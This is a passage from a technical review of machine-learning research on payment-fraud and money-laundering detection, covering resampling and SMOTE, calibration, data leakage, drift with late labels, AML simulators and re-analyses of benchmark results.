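The dispute over SMOTE is therefore partly about which measure to use. The geometric mean favours models that treat the two classes equally, and training on balanced data pushes a model towards this. In the earlier example of two normal distributions two standard deviations apart, the geometric mean is highest when the cut-off is midway between them, where recall is 84% in both classes. But if 1,000 of one million payments are fraudulent, that cut-off produces about 159,000 alerts, of which only one in 190 is correct. Researchers using the geometric mean would count this as a success, but a bank could not review that many alerts.

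The strongest models could achieve the same effect without resampling. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE even on the geometric mean, by about 0.04. Class weights did no better or worse than SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues also tested TabPFN-3.5 on 38 tasks. This neural network, pretrained on artificial data tables, ranked cases better than either the random forest or gradient boosting. SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032.

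Rebalancing remains useful where a firm must use a weak model or software with a fixed threshold. For strong models with a fixed threshold, Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend random oversampling, because SMOTE's synthetic cases worked no better than copies of real ones.

### Damage to calibration

Resampling can make a model's predicted probabilities less accurate while barely changing how well it ranks cases. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients. They made the classes equal in size by undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE, then tested the models on patients in the original class proportions. The median change in ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0),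 rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, where higher is worse.

In one data set, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. Undersampling left XGBoost's ROC-AUC at 0.83 but worsened its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038. Most of the increase came from a constant shift in the log-odds, about what raising the prevalence from 4% to 50% would produce, so the prior-odds formula could have removed much of it.

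SMOTE's errors can be harder to repair because the artificial cases it creates do not follow the same distribution as real ones. On the same diabetes data, SMOTE lowered the ROC-AUC of AutoGluon, which builds and combines models automatically, from 0.84 to 0.73. Rescaling the probabilities cannot reverse this loss, because ROC-AUC depends on how the model ranks cases and rescaling keeps their order. Intharah and colleagues also cite simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the damage from resampling.

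The clearest exception was a set of 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, 1.85% of them dangerously low. Undersampling raised a random forest's ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its PR-AUC from 0.22 to 0.19. The ranking improved overall but got worse near the top, which is the part that would matter most to a bank with few investigators.

These are medical data, and Andersen and colleagues did not test milder resampling, such as one rare case for every four common ones. But the upward shift in scores results from the change in prevalence, so it would affect fraud models too. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, which was not limited to medicine, SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 combinations. None of the 71 studies they reviewed had used a calibration measure to evaluate a method.

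### How leakage produces near-perfect scores

Some published detectors score far higher on the public card data than Musayev's random forest. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, trace many such results to researchers who apparently applied SMOTE to the whole data set before splitting it into training and test sets. A synthetic fraud in the test set may then lie on a line between two frauds in the training set. One study that applied SMOTE before splitting the data reported 100% recall and 99.9% precision.

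Hayat and Magnier deliberately applied SMOTE before separating the test data to show how easily this mistake produces high scores. A neural network with 16 units in its hidden layer reached an F1 of 0.996, and even a network with no hidden layer reached 0.958. Musayev's larger neural network, which used SMOTE only on training data, reached 0.820.

The mistake also makes the test far too easy by inflating the proportion of frauds. Oversampling 492 frauds until they match the number of legitimate payments creates a test set in which half the payments are fraudulent, and more than 99% of those frauds are synthetic. On that test set, the 16-unit network had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 99.9%, which imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At the true prevalence of 0.173%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 18%.

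Hayat and Magnier did not run the same networks on data split before oversampling, which is the correct order, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Evidence that the order matters comes from medicine. According to Intharah and colleagues, more than 20 studies had reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth, but the scores collapsed when other researchers split the data first.

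Resampling before splitting the data is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that applied resampling to a practical problem and examined the full text of 110 of them. They estimate that 37% of such papers made this mistake, with a 95% interval from 26% to 48%. This figure covers all fields, and finance made up less than a tenth of the wider sample, so the rate in fraud research could be quite different.

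High scores can also result from averaging, without any mistake in the experiment. Giusti and colleagues correctly added synthetic frauds only to the training data, and reported an F1 of 93.74% and a recall of 92.85% on a test set with 49 frauds. A detector that caught 42 of the frauds and raised five false alarms would produce both figures if the researchers averaged the scores for fraudulent and legitimate payments. For fraud alone, its recall would be 86% and its F1 would be 87.5%, only slightly above Musayev's unaided random forest.

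### Training for a fixed review capacity

A bank that can review only a fixed number of cases needs the detector that puts the most illicit ones among them. Fraiman and Fraiman measure this with recall, reduced when the detector flags more cases than the bank can review. They assume that investigators choose among the alerts at random. If a detector flags 1,200 customers, including 80% of the illicit ones, and the bank can review only 600, the adjusted recall is 40%.

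Fraiman and Fraiman tested setting the threshold to match the number of cases a bank can review. They used records of Taiwanese credit-card customers, some of whom failed to pay the next month's bill, and resampled them to vary the share of defaulters between 0.5% and 5%. At 2%, a bank with 10,000 customers would have 200 defaulters. If it could review 600 customers, a random forest with its threshold set to select that many would find about 60 defaulters, compared with 12 in a random selection. With the default threshold, the same type of model would find fewer than one. Fraiman and Fraiman describe this as a 187-fold improvement, but it comes from moving the threshold. SMOTE also improved the random forest, though by less, because the amount of oversampling isn't based on how many cases the bank can review.

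Developers can also use capacity to choose a model's settings. A nearest-neighbour model scores a customer by the share of illicit cases among the k most similar past customers, and developers often choose the k that gives the highest accuracy. Fraiman and Fraiman instead chose the k that found the most defaulters within the capacity. Their model performed better than one with k chosen for accuracy and its threshold set to the same capacity, and the advantage was largest when defaulters were rarest.

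They developed a similar method for support vector machines. It starts with no support vectors and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the number of defaulters found within the capacity. It stops when no addition helps or the model reaches a size limit. They report that this method also did better than adjusting the threshold alone.

The nearest-neighbour comparison may make the new method look better than it is, because accuracy is a poor way to choose k when so few customers default. A bank could instead choose the k that gives the highest precision among the 600 highest-scoring customers in a validation set. If the bank reviews exactly 600 customers, that means choosing the k that finds the most defaulters. The same measure works for any model that produces a score.

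## Experiments on drifting data with late labels

Most experiments on resampling use a fixed data set in which every label is known. Other researchers imitate a bank's working conditions by feeding a model one case at a time and holding back each label for a set period. In their tests, late labels did the most harm where drift moved the boundary between the classes, and oversampling rarely made up for the delay. Some methods of adapting to drift made results worse because they discarded the few rare cases the model had learned from.

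### Oversampling in a stream

A streaming classifier updates itself after each label, so it cannot balance its training data in advance. One common method, online bagging, trains a group of models and shows each new case to each model a random number of times. A version called OOB shows the models rare cases more often, while UOB shows them common cases less often. Both need a running estimate of each class's share of the stream. Wang, Minku and Yao, in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, give a formula that updates this estimate after every label:

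new share = θ × old share + (1 − θ) × (1 if the new case belongs to the class, otherwise 0).

A value of θ closer to 1 gives older payments more weight in the estimate. If θ is 0.99 and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the estimated share of fraud jumps to about 1% after each fraud and falls almost to zero before the next. A bank would need a θ much closer to 1, but the estimate would then respond more slowly to a real change in that share.

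Wang and colleagues combined online bagging with several drift detectors that reset the model after an alarm. Their artificial streams had only 3,000 cases, with a drift starting halfway, and in most of them one case in ten belonged to the rare class. In one stream, the common cases moved to a different region but the boundary between the classes stayed the same. Without oversampling, the models caught none of the rare cases. Two detectors that track performance on each class missed the drift in every run, because recall on the rare class was already zero and could not fall. With oversampling-based online bagging (OOB), both detected the drift every time.

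However, detecting the drift did more harm than good. After the drift, the geometric mean of the two recalls was 0.82 for OOB alone, but 0.20 or less with either detector added. Each alarm made the model discard what it had learned, although the old boundary was still correct, and only about 150 rare cases remained in the stream to relearn from. When the two classes swapped places, the old boundary was wrong, but no method performed well and the best geometric mean was about 0.10. Resets would probably do less harm in a longer stream with thousands of rare cases. One detector also improved results on a real stream of tweets, where topics changed quickly.

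### Late labels and second predictions

In those experiments, labels arrived right after the model's prediction, but Awad and Sengar (2026) delayed them in *When Does Oversampling Help?*. They tested 15 streaming classifiers, nine of which rebalance the classes, mostly by oversampling. Their six synthetic streams had 100,000 cases each, and the boundary between the classes moved halfway through, either at once or over 10,000 cases. Labels arrived 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 cases late, which is 0.25, 1 or 2 times the length of the gradual drift. On six real streams, the delay was 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the stream's length.

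They examined two ways to recover from the delay. The first is to score a case again while it waits for its label, once the model has learned from more labels. Suppose labels arrive 10,000 payments late. When payment 60,000 arrives, the model has learned from the first 50,000. Shortly before that payment's own label is due, the model has learned from nearly all of the first 60,000 and can make a better prediction. The second is to oversample the rare cases whose labels have arrived, so that the model learns more from them.

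On the synthetic streams, longer delays made the first predictions worse. Second predictions improved the geometric mean for every rebalancing method on every stream, by 0.10 to 0.14 at the longest delay. The final geometric mean hardly depended on the delay, and UOB, the best method, reached 0.80 at all three delays.

This recovery follows almost automatically from the way Awad and Sengar measured it. They rescored waiting cases after every 100 new labels but counted only the last score before a case's own label arrived. By then, the model had learned from nearly all the labels it would have had at the first prediction without the delay. The improvement therefore shows how much the delay worsens predictions, but it offers little help in stopping fraud. If a cardholder disputes a payment after 60 days, a correct prediction on day 59 comes too late to block it. A second prediction after a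 few days might still help a bank freeze an account or choose which customers to investigate for laundering, but Awad and Sengar did not measure the value of these earlier predictions.

Awad and Sengar expected the harm from late labels to depend on how long the delay was relative to the drift. But they found no clear difference between sudden and gradual drift, even though a delay of 2,500 cases is 2,500 times as long as the sudden drift and a quarter as long as the gradual one. Some of the loss in performance may have been unrelated to drift, because the models apparently started untrained. At the longest delay, they would have had to score the first fifth of the stream before receiving any labels.

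On the real streams, delay did harm only where the data changed in a way that affected the model. In data on forest types, where about 3% of cases were rare, several methods lost more than half of their geometric mean at the 1% delay, and second predictions recovered up to 0.25. In a set of credit applications, delay caused almost no loss, so second predictions had little to recover. Delay also made little difference in a stream of insect recordings, even though a drift detector found 74 changes there, so the number of drift alarms is a poor guide to how much late labels will hurt.

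Awad and Sengar compared the improvement from second predictions with and without oversampling. On the real streams, the difference was statistically significant for only one of nine pairs of methods, which was naive Bayes with and without VFC-SMOTE. Naive Bayes is a simple model that treats features as independent within each class, and VFC-SMOTE applies SMOTE to a window of recent rare cases. Adding VFC-SMOTE increased the improvement by 0.042 on average.

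Even this result is weak. The test treated 15 combinations of data set and delay as independent, but they came from only five data sets. With one result per data set, the same test could not have reached significance. The original test also left out combinations in which second predictions had not helped the oversampler, and this omission favours oversampling.

The comparison also tests only whether oversampling increases the improvement from the first prediction to the second, so it finds no benefit if oversampling improves both predictions by the same amount. On the synthetic streams, VFC-SMOTE raised the final geometric mean of a nearest-neighbour model from 0.61 to about 0.78. Simply lowering the threshold might have achieved much of the same gain, but none of the 15 methods did this.

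On the public card-fraud data, the final geometric mean was 0.897 for naive Bayes without rebalancing, 0.902 for UOB and 0.868 for OOB. VFC-SMOTE did not improve on plain naive Bayes, despite the significant result for that pair. Delaying the labels made little difference, but these data cover only two days, so the longest delay was about half an hour, far shorter than the delay for real fraud labels.

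As in the tests of SMOTE, a detector can have a high geometric mean and still raise far too many false alerts. On the card data, a detector could reach a geometric mean of 0.90 while catching some 420 frauds and raising about 14,000 false alerts. Results on the synthetic streams are even weaker evidence about fraud at realistic prevalence, because at least one case in ten belonged to the rare class.

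### Monitoring without labels

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on the IEEE-CIS data, a public set of 590,540 online payments made over six months, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day windows. The monitor combined changes in the features, the scores and the model's uncertainty with a measure of how old and incomplete the labels were.

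In one test, Solozobov relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, so that the observed fraud rate fell from 3.6% in the first window to 0.2% in the fifth, while the features stayed the same. The monitor did not detect the change in any window. Its result fell below the alarm level in the last two windows, but it fell just as far without the relabelling, because the labels were getting older. The theoretical limit on label-free detection made this outcome almost inevitable.

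The same monitor detected drift in all five windows when Solozobov added random noise to three of the 52 features. It did so again when he also changed labels, but it was reacting to the noise. This was an easy test, because even the smallest amount of noise moved the feature measure to its worst possible value. When fraudsters change their methods, far fewer payments look different. He also counted drift as detected if the monitor's result was clearly worse than in a run without drift, and a bank has no such run.

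A monitor can also raise alarms constantly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* applied a similar monitor to 1.37 million loans issued by Lending Club between 2008 and 2018, with a model trained on the 2008 loans. Even without artificial drift, two of the monitor's four measures had passed their alarm thresholds by 2009, and all four had by 2012. Adding noise after that could not raise the overall alarm further. A bank would probably replace its model more often and compare new cases with more recent ones. That would reduce alarms, but could hide a slow drift already present in the new reference data.

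### When to retrain and what to keep

Every way of updating a supervised model depends on labels, but each needs them for a different purpose.

| Strategy | What it assumes about labels | Main risk when illicit cases are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a schedule | Enough recent labels have arrived by each retraining date | Recent frauds may still count as legitimate |
| Retrain after an alarm | Labels arrive soon enough to reveal a rise in errors | A false alarm can make the model forget useful cases |
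| Train on a sliding window | New labels keep arriving steadily | The window may contain very few frauds |
| Keep an ensemble of old and new models | Recent labels can show which models still work | A few frauds are a noisy basis for choosing between models |

Label-free alarms avoid the wait for a warning, but the bank still needs labels to train the new model.

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods and found that ensembles did best. On artificial streams with gradual drift, an adaptive random forest had an average ROC-AUC of 0.94, compared with at most 0.60 for methods that retrained a single model after an alarm. On two real streams, the best ensemble averaged 0.88 and the best single-model methods 0.78. But the classes in these streams were equally common, and labels arrived immediately. The much larger benchmark by Aguiar and colleagues used 515 imbalanced streams, but it also supplied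 every label.

The adaptive random forest also uses alarms, so the comparison does not show that they are a bad idea. Each tree has its own drift detector, and new trees train in the background to replace those that perform badly, so the forest does not discard everything it has learned at once. The single models retrained on a window of only 50 recent cases. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, there is a 95% chance that 50 payments include no fraud, and even a window of 10,000 would contain only about ten fraudulent payments.

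One solution is to keep frauds for longer than legitimate payments. VFC-SMOTE does this with a separate window of rare cases, but those cases may be out of date. Awad and Sengar warn that artificial cases based on old fraud can reinforce a boundary that is no longer correct. Their synthetic streams hardly tested this danger. They set the window's minimum size at 100 rare cases. At a prevalence of 10%, new rare cases can replace all 100 within about 1,000 cases, but at 0.1% this takes about 100,000.

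Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, compared a fixed isolation forest with others retrained on later data. Ozechi trained the fixed model on the earliest 60% of the IEEE-CIS payments and divided the rest into four consecutive windows. The fixed model's F1 fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last, and its PR-AUC fell by 46%. Models trained on a single later window, with a sixth as many payments, had an F1 6 to 10% higher than the fixed model's in relative terms, but their performance also declined over time.

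These results give little support for retraining on a schedule. Ozechi tested every retrained model on all four windows, and the best F1 in the first window came from a model trained on the third, using payments a bank would not yet have had. The retrained models were isolation forests, which learn without labels, so the experiment does not test the effect of late labels. Over the same four windows, a random forest trained once on labelled payments showed no significant loss of ROC-AUC, so some models may need retraining much less often than others. None of these experiments directly compares retraining on a schedule with retraining after an alarm when labels are late.

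### Explanations after drift

Investigators often see which features contributed most to an alert, but these explanations can become less accurate as the data change. Ozechi tested this by replacing an explanation's five highest-ranked features with their typical values and measuring how much the anomaly score changed. If the explanation is accurate, the score should change substantially. For the isolation forest that was not updated, the change in score was 9% smaller in the last window than in the first. The feature ranking changed only slightly from one window to the next, so a stable ranking does not guarantee that explanations remain equally accurate.

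Updating the model made a bigger difference. Features selected using the old model's explanations had 72 to 77% as much effect on an updated model's scores as features selected using the updated model's own explanations. They still had about 14 times as much effect as features chosen at random, and the gap did not grow over the four windows. Ozechi recommends producing new explanations after every update when investigators or regulators need an accurate account of a decision. Replacing the top five of 376 features in the new explanations changed the model's score by only about 4%, so even these explanations covered only a small part of how the model reached a score.

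## Tests on simulated laundering

The experiments on resampling and drift used card payments, loans or data from outside finance. Laundering is harder to study this way. *TransXion* (2026), which presents a new simulator, explains that researchers can rarely obtain bank records. The labels in those records are also incomplete.

Many researchers write a program that imitates customers, criminals and banks, then train detectors on the payments it generates. In *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023) argue that such data can be better than real data for comparing models, because every label is correct. Their simulator, AMLworld, tracks criminal money from its source. If A pays B $100 of drug money, B passes $50 of it to C and C passes $25 to D, AMLworld labels all three payments as laundering.

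### Four simulators

| Simulator | Size of the public data | Laundering | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld | Six sets of 5 to 180 million payments, over 10 to 97 days | 1 in 807 to 1 in 1,948 payments | Eight, plus criminals' ordinary spending |
| SAML-D | 9.5 million payments over about ten months | About 1 in 1,000 payments | 17 types |
| SynthAML | 16 million payments | 20,000 alerts | None programmed; statistics fitted to one bank |
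| AMLgentex | 100,000 accounts at 12 banks, over 16 weeks | 1.85% of accounts, 0.28% of payments | Chosen by the user |

AMLworld simulates a small economy in which people and companies pay wages, buy supplies and hold accounts at several banks. Some of them earn money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion, and can launder it using eight patterns from AMLSim, an earlier IBM simulator. In a fan-out, one account pays many others, and in a fan-in, many pay one. In a scatter-gather, one account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same destination. In a gather-scatter, many accounts pay one, which then pays many others. Criminals in AMLworld also spend illicit money on wages and supplies, and these payments follow none of the patterns. The public data come in three sizes, each with a higher-illicit (HI) and a lower-illicit (LI) version.

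To show that their simulated data is realistic, Altman and colleagues cite a study of 180 million payments at an Italian bank, which found 855 cases of scatter-gather or gather-scatter. They convert this to one laundering payment in 21,000, close to the rate of one in 21,440 for the same patterns in their LI-Large set. But the conversion implies about ten payments per case, and the only support they cite for this is a limit of 20 accounts per case. The Italian figure also leaves out any cases that the study missed.

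SAML-D expands the range of patterns in AMLSim. SynthAML instead comes from a statistical model, a Gaussian copula, fitted to confidential records from the Danish bank Spar Nord. The model stores each feature's distribution and how strongly the features vary together, then generates artificial records with similar statistics.

*AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLSim with salaries, cash, everyday spending and several banks. Most of the team work at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank.

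### How programmers set the overlap

Users of AMLgentex can adjust how closely laundering payments resemble normal ones. The program draws the amounts for each type of payment from its own normal distribution, cut off at a minimum and a maximum. The public data was generated with a mean of 637 kronor and a standard deviation of 300 for normal payments, and a mean of 799 and a standard deviation of 163 for laundering payments. Ignoring the cut-offs, a random laundering payment is larger than a random normal one about 68% of the time. The most suspicious amount, around 870 kronor, is only 2.3 times as common among laundering payments as among normal ones. Because 0.28% of all payments are laundering, a payment of that size has a 0.6% chance of being illicit. Moving the two means further apart would make detection easier.

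Östman and colleagues based the settings for normal payments on statistics from Swish, a Swedish payment app. They had no such source for launderers, so they searched automatically for settings that would give a decision tree a "false positive rate" of 98%. The target came from industry reports on rule-based monitoring, where the phrase usually means the share of alerts that are false. They therefore chose the amount of overlap between normal and laundering behaviour to make a simple detector perform as badly as banks' rules reportedly do, so the overlap is not evidence about how launderers behave.

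Launderers are easier to detect from their links in the payment network. On average, 52% of a launderer's neighbours in the AMLgentex data are also launderers, compared with 1.85% of all accounts. These links are a strong clue, since a launderer's neighbour is about 28 times as likely to be a launderer as a random account. Östman and colleagues see the mixture of launderers and normal customers among these neighbours as a sign that launderers blend in.

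AMLworld creates overlap mainly through criminals' everyday spending. In LI-Large, 81% of laundering payments belong to no pattern. But the simulator also leaves some unusually easy clues. Fan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Anti-Money Laundering on Mobile Transactions*, found that 4,483 of the 5,177 laundering payments in HI-Small used ACH, a US system for electronic transfers between banks, and none were wire transfers. Flagging every ACH payment would catch 87% of the laundering, with a precision of 0.75%. A model that learned to ignore wire transfers would miss laundering at a bank whose launderers use them.

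SynthAML takes its overlap from real bank records, which is an advantage. However, records of alerts say little about launderers who never triggered one.

### Boosted trees and graph networks on AMLworld

Altman and colleagues compared boosted trees with graph neural networks. They gave the trees extra features that counted cycles, scatter-gathers and other structures around each payment, using only earlier payments. The graph neural networks learned directly from the payment network. They trained both types of model on the first 60% of payments, tuned them on the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%.

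*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* later tested its method, ExSTraQt, with the same time-ordered split. ExSTraQt groups accounts into communities and measures how much of the money entering or leaving an account moves on through other accounts. It then feeds these measurements to a conventional supervised model. The table shows F1 for the laundering class.

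| Model | HI-Small | LI-Small | HI-Medium | LI-Medium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic graph network (GIN) | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| More advanced graph network (PNA) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost with graph features | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| ExSTraQt | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Boosted trees with graph features did at least as well as the graph networks in the original comparison. Newer neural networks have narrowed the gap. FraudGT, which uses the transformer architecture, scored 0.76 on HI-Small and 0.47 on LI-Small, where it beat ExSTraQt, though it used slightly different data splits.

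The clearest evidence that graph features help comes from adding them to ExSTraQt in stages. With only basic payment details, its F1 was 0.48 on HI-Small and zero on LI-Small. Features describing each account's local community raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.42, and all the other features together added only 0.01 to 0.02. But ExSTraQt calculates its features in batches, so a payment's features may reflect later payments, which a bank trying to block the payment would not yet have seen.

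Lower prevalence explains little of the poor results on the LI data. ExSTraQt's F1 was 0.78 on HI-Large but 0.38 on LI-Large, and its recall fell from 70% to 26%. Laundering is about half as common in LI-Large, but this would have lowered F1 only to about 0.74 if recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same. A shortage of examples is also an unlikely cause, because the whole LI-Large set contains about 100,000 laundering payments. According to Altman and colleagues, criminals in the LI data launder less often and their patterns take longer to complete. Their accounts therefore look more like everyone else's at any given time.

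Pooling data can make such patterns easier to see. Altman and colleagues tested this on the 30 busiest simulated banks. F1 was generally higher when the banks trained one shared model than when each trained its own, and rose further when they also combined their payments into one network. Östman and colleagues found only slight gains when simulated banks trained a joint model without pooling their data, and none with logistic regression.

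### Missing labels, wrong labels and new patterns

Östman and colleagues used AMLgentex to test how missing labels affect detectors of laundering accounts. They removed the labels of some accounts and trained five models on the rest, including three graph networks. They measured average precision at recall levels above 60%, because they consider missed launderers an especially serious error.

Performance fell as labels became scarcer. Two graph networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, did best overall and gained the most from extra labels, while the other models improved only modestly. With 60% of the labels, average precision was close to 0.15, about eight times as good as guessing, but roughly 17 of every 20 alerts were still false.

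Missing labels would probably harm detection more at a bank than in these tests. Östman and colleagues left unlabelled accounts out of the training loss, whereas a bank usually counts undetected launderers as legitimate, a problem that positive-unlabelled learning tries to solve. They also trained and tested the models on data from the same 16 weeks, so there was no drift between training and testing.

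AMLgentex can also add three kinds of wrong labels. Class noise switches the labels of random accounts, typology noise marks some members of a laundering pattern as legitimate, and neighbour noise marks accounts as suspicious because they dealt with a launderer. The paper describes these kinds of noise but does not test how much harm they do. With enough data, class noise should leave the ranking of accounts largely intact, because it is random. The other two kinds could distort the ranking, because their errors depend on an account's behaviour or connections.

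In another experiment, the simulated launderers changed their methods halfway through the 16 weeks. They began with fan-in, fan-out and bipartite patterns, then switched to scatter-gather, gather-scatter and stack patterns. In a bipartite pattern, one group of accounts pays another, and a stack chains several bipartite patterns together. Östman and colleagues trained models on the first eight weeks and tested them on eight-week windows, each starting later than the last.

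Performance fell at first, recovered when about half of the test window came from the new period, then fell again. The recovery occurred because scatter-gathers and gather-scatters begin with a fan-out or a fan-in, which the models already recognised. The second fall came as the later stages became more common. A bank that saw such a recovery might wrongly conclude that its detector had adapted.

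### The Rwandan mobile-money study

Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, designed a monitoring system for Rwanda, where several million people pay by phone. They tested it on SAML-D and used no Rwandan records. They trained their main model, LightGBM, on the earliest 6.65 million payments. Its features came only from an account's earlier activity, such as how much it had moved in the past hour, day and week and how many accounts it had dealt with.

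The alert threshold was chosen on the next 1.43 million payments to give about 90% precision. The test period had 1,425,678 payments, about 1,697 of them laundering. The model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, so its precision was 89% but its recall was only 3.8%. Its PR-AUC was 0.047, about 39 times what random guessing would give.

Looser thresholds allow a fairer comparison with the study's simple rules, which flagged unusually large payments and payments between banks in different countries. The numbers of cases in the table are calculated from the recall that Nahimana and Gaba report.

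| Method | Payments flagged | Laundering caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LightGBM, strict threshold | 72 | 64 | 3.8% | 89% |
| LightGBM, top 1% of scores | 14,257 | 236 | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| LightGBM, top 5% of scores | 71,284 | 580 | 34.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple rules | 152,464 | 525 | 30.9% | 0.3% |

LightGBM caught more laundering than the rules did, with fewer than half as many alerts. Nahimana and Gaba present a much larger benefit, with the workload cut to about a thousandth, but at the strict threshold the model also misses most of the laundering that the rules catch.

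Their counts do not support their claim that the model caught payments of 50,000 or more reliably and payments below 1,000 comparatively well. The model missed 257 laundering payments below 1,000, so its recall there would be only 20% even if all 64 of its correct alerts had been in that range. It missed another 51 payments of 50,000 or more, so by the same reasoning its recall there was at most 56%.

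Class weights appeared to help a great deal. Removing them lowered PR-AUC from 0.047 to 0.029, a larger drop than from removing the features that describe account behaviour. In most of the earlier experiments with strong models, weighting did not improve on a well-chosen threshold. However, the drop comes from a single run, and Nahimana and Gaba also say that varying the weights changed PR-AUC by no more than 5%. Combining LightGBM with five other detectors, three of them anomaly detectors, made almost no difference. Of the combined system's 65 alerts, 59 were correct.

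### Why other papers report F1 above 0.8

The Rwandan study's LightGBM has an F1 of 0.07 at its strict threshold. Selecting the top 1% of scores instead would lower it to 0.03. ExSTraQt and CRP-AML, a model by Fan and colleagues, both have F1 scores above 0.8 on some AMLworld data.

| Study | Data | What the model classifies | Test data | Main features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Nahimana and Gaba | SAML-D | Payments | Later payments | Account's own history | F1 0.07 |
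| ExSTraQt without graph features | AMLworld HI-Small | Payments | Later payments | Payment details | F1 0.48 |
| ExSTraQt | AMLworld HI-Small | Payments | Later payments | Graph features | F1 0.79 |
| Fan and colleagues | AMLworld HI-Small | Payments | 20% of payments, not split by time | Account profiles and risk rates | F1 0.83 |
| Östman and colleagues | AMLgentex | Accounts | Same period as training | Account activity and network | Average precision 0.15 |

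Much of the gap probably comes from the data. Laundering is about as rare in HI-Small as in SAML-D, and both studies tested on later payments, yet ExSTraQt reached 0.48 on HI-Small without graph features. AMLworld's easy clues, such as the heavy use of ACH, may explain part of this difference. Adding graph features raised ExSTraQt's score from 0.48 to 0.79. Nahimana and Gaba counted an account's direct contacts but did not follow money through longer chains, so graph features might improve their results too.

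The score for CRP-AML is less trustworthy. The model compares each payment with profiles of the sender and receiver, including their usual amounts, currencies and partners. This could help distinguish a company's routine €50,000 payment from a student's first payment of that size. But Fan and colleagues replaced the time-ordered split with an 80–20 split, arguing that the profiles already captured past behaviour. If they divided the payments at random, parts of the same laundering scheme could be in both the training and test data. They also report scores on validation data, the kind of data they used to choose the model's settings.

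Some features may have leaked the test labels as well. CRP-AML uses the share of payments that are laundering for each currency, payment method and range of amounts. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) lists the laundering payments in HI-Small by pattern, 5,177 in total. That matches the number behind Fan and colleagues' rates for payment methods, so they apparently calculated those rates from the whole data set, including the test cases. This leak alone may have had little effect, because most of the rates are averages over many payments. However, the comparison with models tested on later payments is unfair, and it does not show how much account profiles help.

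A random split also hides drift. Deprez and colleagues used one in their own tests because AMLworld's data change so much over time. Their paper also shows that results can depend strongly on the unit of analysis. In HI-Small, 1.2% of accounts are illicit if one laundering payment is enough to make an account illicit, but only 0.013% are if more than 90% of an account's payments must be laundering. In LI-Large, only 0.06% of payments are laundering, but 6.3% of accounts have at least one. Flagging accounts at random would therefore give a precision of 6.3%, about 100 times the precision of flagging payments at random.

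### From a simulator to a bank

Simulators are most useful for experiments in which researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same, because nobody can observe the same real bank customer with and without the laundering. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, which proposes using a language model to help assess alerts, relies mainly on SynthAML but uses AMLSim for these experiments. Researchers can remove a laundering pattern or weaken one warning sign in the simulated data and see whether the assessment changes. If the model rates an account as equally suspicious after the laundering has been removed, the rating was based on something else.

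A model that scores well on one simulated dataset may score poorly on a similar one. Altman and colleagues trained models on the HI data and tested them on the LI data. This worked well on the medium-sized sets, where LightGBM's F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.21 when it was trained on the LI data itself. On the small sets, both boosted-tree models and the graph network scored almost zero, although the same simulator had generated all the data. Further training on LI-Small raised the graph network's F1 to 0.27.

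These simulated data sets differ from real bank data in more ways than they differ from each other. AMLgentex gives its banks similar customers, products and identity checks, and its launderers do not learn from being caught. SAML-D has no missing values and no information about phones, SIM cards or the agents who handle cash for mobile-money users. A bank can calibrate AMLgentex to its own payments, but it would still have to guess how undetected launderers behave.

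Nahimana and Gaba therefore propose running their system alongside a payment provider's existing rules for three to six months without letting it affect any decisions. Investigators could then check how many of its extra alerts were correct.

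## Re-analyses of the Elliptic Bitcoin data

Researchers who want data on real rather than simulated crime often use the Bitcoin transactions that the analytics company Elliptic released in 2019. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) presented the data and a first set of detectors in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, counted 1,154 citations of that paper by October 2026. Several re-analyses from 2026 suggest that many of the detectors' high scores depend on how researchers divided and prepared the data.

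### The data and the closure of a dark market

The data consist of 49 snapshots, or time steps, taken about two weeks apart from January 2016 to October 2017. Each contains transactions that appeared on the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger, within three hours of one another. Payments link transactions only within the same snapshot.

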